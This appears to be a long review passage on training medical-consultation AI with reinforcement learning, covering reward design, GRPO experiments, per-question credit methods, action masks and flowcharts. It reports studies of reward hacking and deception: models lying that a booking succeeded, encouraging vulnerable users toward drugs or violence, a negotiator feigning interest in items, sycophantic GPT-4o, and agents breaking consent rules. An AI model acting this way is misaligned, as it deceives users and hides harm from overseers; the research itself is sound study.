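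The opposite problem arises when a policy's training examples have a gap. Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned a diagnostics policy on conversations with every high-risk case removed. The policy never chose emergency treatment in any sampled conversation, so reinforcement learning would have had no successful example to strengthen.

They then made a milder version that kept 30 percent of the high-risk examples. This policy chose emergency treatment in 21 percent of sampled conversations and scored −0.285 on high-risk cases. Its overall score of 0.337 was still higher than that of any GRPO policy they trained on the task from the untrained model with a single reward per conversation, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have ranked it near the top.

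They tried to repair this policy with two forms of GRPO that reward information gathering (described at the end of this section). The test set had 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. The first method raised the high-risk score to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases that the policy handled nearly optimally at least once in 12 attempts fell from 100 to 14 percent. The resulting policy asked high-risk patients only 1.4 questions on average. The second method raised the high-risk score to 0.040, and its policy asked 4.3 questions per conversation. The share handled nearly optimally at least once fell to 36 percent for high-risk cases, and from 92 to 16 percent for patients with nothing seriously wrong.

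So both methods made the worst errors rarer, but neither taught the policy to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* gives some reason to expect such limits. On mathematics problems, GRPO made the majority answer across repeated attempts correct more often, but it did not increase the share of problems that the model solved at least once. If the example conversations lack emergencies, adding some is probably safer than relying on reinforcement learning to find the right responses.

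### Bargaining with a simulated partner

A policy can also score well by exploiting the program it trains against. An early example comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a Facebook study of negotiation. Two parties divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each party. Each party scores the total value of the items it receives, up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

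Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then had the network negotiate against a copy of itself and reinforced the messages that led to valuable deals. When they updated both copies, the messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the deal and did not penalize bad English. They therefore froze one copy and inserted a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement.

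That kept the English readable, but it didn't make the policy better at negotiating with people:

| Policy | Score against the frozen copy | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, reinforcement and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

With planning, the system simulated several endings for each possible message and sent the message with the best expected result. The reinforced policies often repeated the same demand in different words. The frozen copy tended to give in, but people walked away, even though they then scored no points. Some policies also pretended to want a worthless item so they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and it was rare in the training data because the human negotiators were generally honest.

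The best score against people, 5.2, came from adding planning to the imitation policy without reinforcement learning. In a medical system, the frozen copy corresponds to the simulated patient. If simulated patients put up with abrupt questioning and real ones stop replying, the training score will not reflect the difference.

### When users supply the score

Designers often cannot assign a value to every outcome, so they ask users whether they liked the reply. A patient who hopes his chest pain is heartburn may well give a higher rating to a system that agrees with him.

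Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B, an open language model that had already had safety training. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors. After a few rounds of training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

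The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users willing to reward such encouragement. The background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model behaved badly with the vulnerable 2 percent and appropriately with nearly everyone else. It did no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

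Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

No real users took part, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. The experiment therefore can't show how often real ratings would lead to this behavior, but it shows that a small group of users can be enough to produce it and that it may not be visible in average results.

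A milder version of this happened with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

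The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The new model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. None of the release tests measured flattery. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. But the case shows why a trial with users can't detect this problem if it measures the same approval that the reward does.

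Reinforcement learning can raise the score and worsen decisions even when the reward accurately predicts user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a model that predicted how often users would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate in live use. The paper still recommends against using the model without checks on accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

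### When training amplifies agreement

In 2026, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when optimizing a reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Let p be the share of replies that agree before training. Reward optimization, in its ideal form, multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If m₁ is the average weight of agreeing replies, m₀ that of correcting ones and Z the average over all replies, the share that agrees changes by

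p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the man insists that his chest pain is heartburn, and the policy agrees in 20 percent of its replies. If agreeing replies have an average weight of 2 and correcting replies have an average weight of 1, then Z is 1.2, and the share of agreeing replies rises by 0.16 / 1.2, or about 13 percentage points, to a third. If the policy had never agreed before training, p would be 0 and training would leave it at 0.

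The same formula holds for any behavior that a reply or conversation either has or lacks, such as deciding after one question. Training makes the behavior more common whenever conversations with it have a higher average weight than those without it. The proof assumes perfect optimization, so real training will follow the formula only roughly.

Shapira and colleagues also used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Some replies agreed with the user and others corrected the mistake. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

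It is less clear that human raters are to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large datasets in which people chose between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, with gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But there were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point gap in favor of agreement among one dataset's replies to false claims about moral and personal matters.

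They then tested rewards from a language model acting as a judge. A model wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". GRPO training on 20 such sets of instructions produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9 percent of replies, compared with 36.9 percent with instructions that favored the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and was still growing when training stopped at 1,000.

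That is a small effect in one small model, and the researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. But developers of medical systems often use a language model to judge qualities such as empathy, and a judge with badly worded instructions could reward false reassurance.

### Whether a better reward is enough

Designers might be able to fix these rewards by adding what they left out. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would work, a penalty on replies that agree with a false belief. They did not train a model with this penalty. Using it would require a detector that can tell agreement from tact, and training would push the policy toward replies that the detector misjudges.

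More detailed rewards can be exploited in much the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. When the reward counted how many of the reviewers' points the model had covered, the model produced far too many critiques. A second version of the reward also penalized irrelevant points, but with long training the model repeated identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final judgments fell.

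*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from the company that makes Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In simulated conversations, rewarding user agreement alone raised the predicted chance that users would return nearly as much as rewarding a mixture of many signals did. But with agreement alone, users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less, which made them seem less distressed. The mixture, which included signs of insight and of complaint, avoided this. The company trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of its own alternative replies and tested it with real users. More of them returned, and they showed more of the behaviors that the company associates with progress in therapy.

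But when Zhu and colleagues optimized the same mixture with GRPO, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content. Simulated users showed less insight and disengaged more often, although the reward was meant to discourage both. A reward that works with one training method can therefore fail with another that searches more freely.

The most direct test of the optimist's reply comes from Murphy and Saenz, who added a reward for useful questions. They measured uncertainty about the patient's condition by its entropy, H, which is highest when all conditions are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A question earns credit equal to the drop in entropy that its answer causes. If two conditions are equally likely and an answer makes one of them 90 percent likely, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, for a credit of about 0.37. The training score becomes

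R = U(μ, a) − 0.03n + λ · (total drop in entropy)

where λ sets how much information is worth. The tests still used the original score without the credit.

On the diagnostics task, they also tried a stronger version with two phases. In the first phase, the policy could only ask questions, and its reward depended on how well its findings revealed the patient's condition. In the second, it made a decision from those findings alone.

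| Diagnostics policy | Overall score | High-risk score | Moderate cases handled well at least once in 12 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Information credit (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Two phases, after 40 updates | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Two phases, after 60 updates | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

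Information credit clearly helped with the 35 moderate cases, and this held over three runs. On the two high-risk cases, it only brought the policy back to the level of the untrained model. The policy still asked high-risk patients an average of 1.1 to 1.5 questions.

The two-phase policy looks best after 40 updates, but the researchers chose that stopping point by looking at the test cases, and after 20 more updates its advantage on high-risk cases was gone. The result also comes from a single run. Among patients with nothing seriously wrong, the share the policy handled well at least once had fallen from 48 to 4 percent by the 40th update, because it kept asking them questions.

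The results on the refill task support the optimistic view even less. Early in training, the policy trained with information credit still had a high-risk score of 0.205, while the policy trained only on outcomes had already fallen to −0.007. By the end of training, they scored 0.043 and 0.032, respectively.

The amount of credit matters a great deal, as the dosing task shows. The best possible policy there asks 2.8 questions on average.

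| Dosing policy | Questions | Conversations with one question | Overall score | Score with high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| GRPO, λ = 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task lowers the entropy by about 0.33. With λ at 0.03, asking it earns a credit of 0.01 but incurs a penalty of 0.03, so the policy still scores higher by not asking. With λ at 0.1, the credit is 0.033, slightly more than the penalty. With λ at 0.2, the credit is more than twice the penalty, so the policy scores higher by asking even when the answer can't change the dose.

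At the setting of 0.1, the policy asked nearly the right number of questions on average, but it mostly asked almost nothing or almost everything. It asked one question in 62 percent of the conversations, so the others must have averaged about 5.4, in a task with six findings. Its overall score was also lower than that of the untrained model, which already asked about the right number on average. Even an ideal policy would gain only 0.075 over the best fixed dose in this task.

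The policy that asked the fewest questions scored highest for patients with a high clot risk. It treated aggressively with little information, which suits patients who are likely to have a clot but endangers those who are likely to bleed. The test set had only six patients with a high clot risk, and each setting had only one training run, so the exact scores are unreliable. However, the number of questions rises steeply once the credit exceeds the cost.

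This kind of credit would also be hard to use in a real clinic. Murphy and Saenz could calculate the entropy because they had written their own table of probabilities for every condition and finding, which a hospital does not have. A large drop in entropy is not always useful either, since an answer can distinguish between two conditions that need the same treatment.

Finally, the credit is described as a dense reward for individual questions, but GRPO receives only the total. The entropy after each question is the starting point for the next, so the drops add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. That total goes into the conversation's single score, so a question about whether pain is spreading still gets the same advantage as one about breakfast. Crediting each question separately requires a different training method.

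## Training methods that credit each question

Some of the first diagnosis policies trained with reinforcement learning gave each question its own value, because they chose from a short list of questions. Language models have no such list, so newer methods have to estimate a question's value another way.

### When the questions fit on a list

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, built a policy from 710 children's records on a Chinese health website. The records covered four common illnesses, including bronchitis and infant diarrhea. A simulated patient began with the symptoms in the parent's first message, then answered "true", "false" or "not sure" when the policy asked about any of 67 symptoms. The policy earned 44 points for a correct diagnosis, and lost 22 for a failure and 1 for each turn.

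The training method, called Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each turn, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With γ at 0.9, a question whose answer makes a 44-point diagnosis possible is worth −1 + 0.9 × 44 = 38.6. A useless question asked just before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 38.6 = 33.7.

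On 142 held-out records, the policy of Wei and colleagues reached the right diagnosis in 65 percent of simulated conversations and took 5.1 turns on average. Handwritten rules reached it in 23 percent and took 17 turns. An ordinary classifier was right 59 percent of the time from the parent's first message alone, and 71 percent when it also had the symptoms from the original conversation with a doctor. The policy's questions therefore added about half of the 12 points that those symptoms added, but a 6-point gain on 142 records is only eight or nine children.

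Policies like this one still asked repeated and irrelevant questions. In 2019, another group tried to prevent this by building known links between symptoms and diseases into the network that chose the next question. Both systems needed a fixed list of symptoms, whereas a language model can ask about anything in any words.

### What one question is worth

Suppose a language model is talking to the man with the tight chest, and it could ask either whether the pain spreads or what he had for breakfast. Researchers let the conversation continue ten times from each question. Eight of the ten conversations end in the right decision after the question about spreading pain, compared with four of ten after the question about breakfast.

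If the policy is equally likely to ask either question, its chance of success beforehand is 0.6. The credit for a question is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it:

- Spreading pain: 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2
- Breakfast: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

On average, GRPO would reinforce the better question and discourage the worse one. If the 20 conversations formed one group and each success scored 1, every token in a successful conversation would get an advantage of +0.82, and every token in a failed one would get −1.22. The average advantage would be +0.41 for the question about spreading pain and −0.41 for the one about breakfast. But training would still reinforce the breakfast question in four successful conversations and discourage the better question in two failed ones.

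Crediting each question removes much of this noise, so the policy should need fewer conversations to learn the same thing. The definition of success stays the same, however, so if the score doesn't account for a danger, the credit for each question won't either.

Running ten continuations of every candidate question at every turn would be very expensive. The methods below try to get similar information for less.

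### ATPO: exploring branches

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, turned medical exam questions into consultations. The policy sees an opening sentence about the patient, the exam question and its possible answers. The simulated patient, a language model, has a list of further facts and answers only from that list. Training then builds a tree of conversations:

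1. The policy writes four candidate messages, and the simulated patient answers each one.
2. A second network, called the critic, predicts the final score from each of the four resulting states.
3. If the predictions differ a lot, or their average is far from what the critic predicted before the message, the method keeps all four branches. Otherwise it usually keeps one at random.
4. This continues until there are 128 branches. The policy then finishes every conversation, and a program scores the answers, with 3 points for a correct one.

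The credit for a message is the critic's prediction after the message minus its prediction before the message. In the chest-pain example, an accurate critic would predict 1.8 points before either question, 2.4 after the question about spreading pain and 1.2 after the question about breakfast, so the credits would be +0.6 and −0.6. Every token in a message would get the same credit. Training uses these credits to update the policy and the average results of the branches to update the critic.

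The method therefore depends on a good critic. In one variant, Cao and colleagues gave less weight to the critic's errors in states that many branches shared. The critic's predictions became unreliable, and the policy went back to answering without asking any questions.

Three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model were trained on 14,256 cases. On MedQA, a set of 1,268 cases based on US medical licensing questions, the largest model (8 billion parameters) answered 53.8 percent correctly after imitation, 57.9 percent after GRPO and 64.1 percent after ATPO. A simpler method that always split the tree in two reached 61.8 percent, so most of ATPO's gain over GRPO came from branching itself rather than from choosing where to branch. On another set, MedMCQA, the simpler method scored slightly higher than ATPO, at 54.7 percent against 53.7.

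The ATPO result on MedQA had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs. These were presumably repeated tests of one trained policy, because models that were not trained in the experiment also have such a spread. If so, the standard deviation does not show how much the result varies between training runs. When Cao and colleagues used a different language model to simulate the patient, accuracy on MedQA changed by only 0.1 points. The share of questions the patient could answer rose during training, but they did not report how many questions the policy asked.

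### ProMed and PCQC: crediting what an answer reveals

Crediting a question only for what the patient's answer reveals takes less computation than also considering the rest of the conversation. Murphy and Saenz did this with a table of probabilities, and *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead.

Each of their training cases comes with a full list of facts about the patient. They score each fact by its Shapley value, which is how much the fact raises the model's log-probability of the right answer, averaged over all the orders in which the facts could come up. Suppose breathlessness and spreading pain each raise the log-probability by 0.1 alone, but by 1.0 together. Whichever fact comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds 0.9, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, compared with the 0.1 it would get if judged by itself.

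A question earns credit for the new facts it brings out, weighted by their importance. If the final answer is correct, the question also gets a share of the reward for that answer, in proportion to its credit. Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.3 percent over the best earlier methods. However, their formula converts Shapley values into weights that are always positive, so even a misleading fact earns some credit, and there is no penalty for asking. This reward could therefore encourage too many questions, as a large information credit did in Murphy and Saenz's dosing task.

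Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, also give credit to questions that the policy considered but did not ask. At a given point in a training conversation, the policy writes four candidate messages. A simulated patient with access to the whole case answers every question among them, but only the first one becomes part of the conversation. A separate language model, which training leaves unchanged, reads the conversation with each question and answer added, and gives a probability u to the correct diagnosis. The credit for candidate i is

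(uᵢ − average of u) / standard deviation of u

Training raises the probability of questions with positive credit and lowers that of questions with negative credit, including questions the policy never asked. At the same time, ordinary GRPO rewards correct final diagnoses, using four complete conversations per case. The hidden facts and the scoring model are needed only in training.

Li and colleagues found that this credit identifies better questions, though the advantage is modest. They had the trained policy write four questions for the opening of each of 128 MedQA cases, then continued the conversation eight times from each question. Conversations that began with the highest-scoring question ended in the right diagnosis 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for a question picked at random (95 percent confidence interval for the gain, 1.4 to 7.0 points).

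### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with each method, using the same 14,256 cases as Cao and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses, with the standard deviation over the three training runs.

| | Imitation only | GRPO | ATPO | PCQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,268 cases) | 46.7 | 56.3 ± 0.7 | 56.7 ± 1.0 | 62.5 ± 1.6 |
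| MedicalExam (150) | 52.7 | 61.6 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 4.1 | 61.8 ± 1.5 |
| MedMCQA (536) | 41.2 | 49.2 ± 0.5 | 50.1 ± 3.6 | 54.5 ± 1.1 |
| iCRAFT-MD (139) | 57.6 | 67.9 ± 4.2 | 67.6 ± 1.3 | 73.6 ± 0.8 |
| Average questions per conversation | 1.46 | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

PCQC clearly did best on MedQA. When Li and colleagues compared one PCQC policy with one GRPO policy case by case, PCQC scored 5.5 points higher on MedQA, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.7. But they had also used MedQA to develop the method and to decide which version of each policy to keep. On the other three sets, the intervals included zero. The gain on MedMCQA is still probably real, since it is large compared with the variation between training runs. There was essentially no gain on MedicalExam.

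Training on all four candidate questions seems to help. In a test with one training run each, the full method averaged 63.0 percent over the four sets, while a version that compared the four questions but trained only on the one it had asked averaged 60.0 percent. PCQC took slightly less computing time than GRPO, which used 32 conversations per case.

The results for ATPO are harder to explain. Cao and colleagues found that it beat GRPO by 6 points on MedQA, but Li and colleagues reran the comparison and found a difference of 0.4 points. ATPO improved on the imitation policy by about 10 points in both papers, while GRPO improved on it by 4 points in the first and nearly 10 in the second. The two teams started from different imitation policies and used different simulated patients, which may explain the discrepancy. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods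 they compare it with, so I would discount the advantage each paper reports for its own.

Policies that asked more questions were not consistently more accurate. GRPO raised the number of questions from 1.46 to 2.25, but lowered it in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostics task, probably because that task penalized questions and this one did not. The ATPO policy asked fewer questions than the imitation policy and was about as accurate as the GRPO policy. All of these policies could see the possible answers before asking anything, so one or two questions were much more useful than they would be with a real patient.

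### Rare answers that matter a lot

Neither Cao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues give separate results for high-risk cases, so an average gain could hide worse performance on those cases, as it did in some of Murphy and Saenz's experiments.

The PCQC formula could even make such a loss more likely, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a slightly better question and a much better one. Suppose that for 99 of 100 patients with a tight chest, asking about breakfast raises the probability of the correct diagnosis by half a percentage point more than asking whether the pain spreads. For the hundredth patient, who is having a heart attack, asking whether the pain spreads raises it by 60 percentage points more than asking about breakfast. Summed over all 100 patients, asking about spreading pain has the larger effect by 60 − 49.5 = 10.5 points.

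But if these are the only two candidates, the formula gives the better one +0.71 and the other −0.71, whatever the size of the gap. The question about spreading pain gets −0.71 for 99 patients and +0.71 for one, so training discourages it. With four candidates the credit can vary more, but it cannot exceed 1.5. The GRPO part of the training would counteract this discouragement only weakly, since a missed heart attack is one failure in 100 conversations. This effect is a prediction from the formula, and Li and colleagues did not test for it.

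### ResidencyRL: a more detailed score for the whole encounter

Liévin and colleagues trained Google's ResidencyRL from Gemini 3.5 Flash using GRPO, with a single score per conversation and no credit for individual questions, and focused on the cases and the score. An earlier system, DoctorAgent-RL, used the same approach in conversations of up to 10 turns. ResidencyRL allows 60 messages and eight structured commands, so an encounter can run from the first greeting to a written treatment plan.

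The score ranges from −3 to 3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, awards up to 3 points for quality, with a third for the treatment plan, two ninths for the diagnosis, and the rest for history-taking, communication, documentation and style. Penalties are then subtracted. In adversarial cases, where the patient may play down a dangerous symptom, the penalty is 3 points each for under-triage and for missing a red flag (a sign of serious danger), so an otherwise perfect encounter with one of these errors scores 0. The penalty for skipping a required screening question is 2 points, and length is not penalized until the conversation reaches 30 turns.

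The choice of cases can partly make up for the lack of credit for individual questions. In 15 percent of the training mix, the correct diagnosis depends on one fact that the patient reveals only when asked a specific question, such as the name of the blood-pressure pill in the case of the woman with swollen lips. When the policy holds several conversations about such a case, those that include the question should usually score higher, so training reinforces the question along with everything else in those conversations.

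A single score for the whole encounter can also reward bad habits. The simulated patient answers only the first question in each message. In the conversation about swollen lips, the policy asked about ibuprofen and stomach pain in one message, and about allergies and relatives with unexplained swelling in another. The patient answered about ibuprofen and allergies, and the policy never went back to the other two questions. It still reached the right diagnosis, and the score gives those two messages the same advantage as the one that uncovered the lisinopril. Cancer specialists who reviewed the trained policy's work on other cases also noticed that it kept asking several questions at once.

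Even so, training made the policy more thorough. The median conversation grew from about 18 to 23 turns, and the policy made some dangerous errors less often in 200 adversarial test cases:

| Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triage | 4.0% | 4.5% |

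The first two improvements are large, but the third could be chance. Under-triage also went from eight patients to nine, so better questioning did not lead to safer judgments of urgency. On two outside benchmarks, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4 to 85.6 percent (215 cases) and from 53.5 to 60.0 percent (200 cases based on real hospital records). Neither gain was statistically significant. The published confidence intervals cover only variation between cases, not between training runs.

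The same automated grader counted the errors in the table and supplied the reward in training, and Liévin and colleagues found that it was systematically biased in favor of the trained model. The true drop in missed red flags may therefore be smaller than 14 points.

Doctors who did not know which model was which provide better evidence. They compared 97 pairs of consultations with simulated patients and preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7 percent of them. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred the trained model in 42.3 percent of pairs and the original in 3.1 percent, and called the rest a tie. The grader's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the doctors only chose the better consultation in each pair and did not count missed dangers, and their cases did not come from the adversarial set. No real patients took part in this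 experiment or the ATPO and PCQC experiments, so how often any of these policies would miss an emergency in a clinic is still unknown.

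## Rules and limits placed around a learned policy

Better training can make dangerous decisions rarer, but it can't rule out any particular one. Designers can rule out specific decisions by putting ordinary program code between the policy and the patient, or by letting the policy make only part of the decision. Staff can read the code, and it runs in every conversation, including those unlike anything in training. But it relies on the system's record of the patient, which can be wrong.

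### Setting forbidden actions to zero

An action mask is a rule that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the policy chooses. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, combined masks with a small neural network. On each turn, the developer's code reads the facts gathered so far and returns a list with a 1 for each permitted action and a 0 for each forbidden one. For example, the action of placing a phone call gets a 0 until the system knows the number. The system multiplies the network's probabilities by this list, m, and rescales them to sum to 1:

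π′(a | s) = m(a, s) · π(a | s) / Σ m(a′, s) · π(a′ | s)

Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to reassuring the man with the tight chest, 0.3 to asking about his breathing and 0.1 to referring him. The hospital forbids reassurance until the system has asked about breathing, so the mask sets the probability of reassurance to zero. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 for the question and 0.25 for the referral. In live use, a Hybrid Code Network takes the most probable action, so it asks the man about his breathing.

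The system cannot reassure the user until the record shows that it has asked about breathing, however highly the network ranks reassurance. A programmer can confirm this by reading the code, without running test conversations.

The mask guarantees nothing else. The odds between the question and the referral are still three to one, so the policy is no better at choosing between them. The mask also stops applying once the system has asked the question, so if the man answers that he can hardly breathe, the policy can still reassure him on the next turn. A better rule would forbid reassurance unless he has said that his breathing is normal. Designers also need a fallback, such as calling a nurse, in case the rules together forbid every action.

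Masks did not improve the network's choices in tests on conversations with human users. On recorded restaurant dialogs, the basic network produced exactly the right reply in 54.0 percent of turns without a mask and 53.1 percent with one. On artificial dialogs, the mask reduced the number of training examples needed. For two customer-support tasks at Microsoft, the researchers wrote no mask because any question could reasonably follow any other. A mask can only be written if someone can state a precondition, such as checking for allergies before recommending a drug.

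It also needs a list of actions, which a language model writing free text does not have. A program can still block structured commands, like those that ResidencyRL uses to submit an urgency rating. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to some replies. In its hospital-booking example, the model proposes its next step, and a program checks whether the required earlier steps have happened. If a user writes "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the program stops the model from announcing a result before making the booking. The program then sends the model a description of the error and lets it try again.

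This check works only if the proposed step matches the words the user reads. If the proposed step is a question about breathing, the message could still begin with "This is probably nothing serious".

### Dividing the decision

Designers can also let something other than the learned policy make part of the decision. In companion learning, handwritten rules make many of the decisions at first, and the learned policy gradually takes over. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried this with a restaurant service and three rules in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*.

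The learner's confidence was estimated by running its network 32 times on each turn, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and counting how often each action was chosen. If 24 of the 32 runs chose the same action, the confidence was 0.75. The rules controlled fewer turns as the learner's average confidence over recent dialogs rose, and they were permanently removed once that average had stayed above a threshold for long enough.

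The rules alone completed 69.5 percent of simulated dialogs. The learner reached 75.1 percent with their help and 74.9 percent without it, so the rules made almost no difference to the final result. They helped much more early in training. The learner's weak start lost roughly 258 successful dialogs out of 10,000 without the rules and about 19 with them, compared with what the rules alone would have achieved.

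The safety that Chen and colleagues describe concerns only average performance. Once the learner is confident in ordinary dialogs, it stops getting the teacher's help in unusual ones too. Consulting the rules whenever confidence is low on the current turn would be safer, but all 32 runs can still produce the same wrong action if the same gap in the training data affects them all.

*MEDCOD* (Compton, Valmianski and colleagues, 2021) uses an expert system to decide what to ask a patient and a neural network to word the question. The expert system uses a medical database of 830 diseases and 2,052 findings, with ratings of how strongly each finding suggests each disease. It might select "abdominal pain" as the next finding, while a separate classifier selects a tone such as empathy, before the network writes the question.

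Medical professionals rated the questions for 100 points in real consultations. MEDCOD scored 4.87 out of 5 for medical accuracy and 3.89 for empathy, while a version trained only on expert-written questions scored 4.96 and 2.77. MEDCOD's loss of accuracy is small, but it can affect later decisions. Compton and colleagues give the example of a network that should ask about abdominal pain but instead asks, "Do you have severe abdominal pain?" A patient with moderate pain would truthfully answer no, and the expert system would then continue as if the patient had no pain.

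*Learning When to Ask* (Cenacchi, Richards and Cao, 2025) describes a simulated mental-health interviewer in which the learned policy has even less influence. The system asks all 25 items of two standard questionnaires word for word. The policy adjusts five settings, such as how long to wait before replying, each within fixed upper and lower limits. Rules also check any follow-up questions, but the researchers did not measure how many bad questions these rules stopped.

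### A language model held to a flowchart

Flowcharts leave the medical decision to a written protocol and use the language model to understand the patient. A battlefield-care assistant discussed in a later section uses them too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a system called TriageMD from 100 flowcharts in an American Medical Association guide. It works in three steps:

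1. A search program and a language model choose the flowchart that best fits the patient's age, sex and main complaint.
2. The model reads each answer and decides whether it means yes or no, and whether the patient sounded certain. The program follows the matching arrow only if the answer is clear. Otherwise it asks again.
3. The model puts the flowchart's next question or recommendation into friendly language.

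A clinician can review the path any patient took and change the system by editing a chart. If no chart fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Liu and colleagues tested the steps separately, on patient messages written by four language models. The system handled 99.10 percent of 37,200 individual replies acceptably, including cases where it misread an answer but had low confidence and asked again. It chose the right chart first for only 84.66 percent of opening statements. A common cause of confusion was patients mentioning related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath.

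Errors accumulate over a whole conversation. If a chart asks eight questions and the system handles each answer acceptably 99.1 percent of the time, it completes 0.991⁸, or about 93 percent, of conversations without an unacceptable error. Accounting for the chance of starting on the wrong chart lowers that to about 79 percent. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, and not every error would change the final advice. But the system could not detect that it was on the wrong chart or had followed the wrong branch. Real patients might also be harder to understand than simulated ones.

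### How often language models follow written procedures

Putting the whole procedure into a language model's instructions takes less work, but recent tests show that current models often get the right result while breaking the rules.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests models that act on behalf of patients in simulated cases. The models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 runs they lacked a necessary permission, and most permission failures across the benchmark involved the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6 percent, but broke a rule in 36 percent of them, so it completed only about 52 percent of all its cases without breaking a rule. Across all models, the share of completed runs with a broken rule rose from 11 percent on the easiest cases to 45 percent on the hardest.

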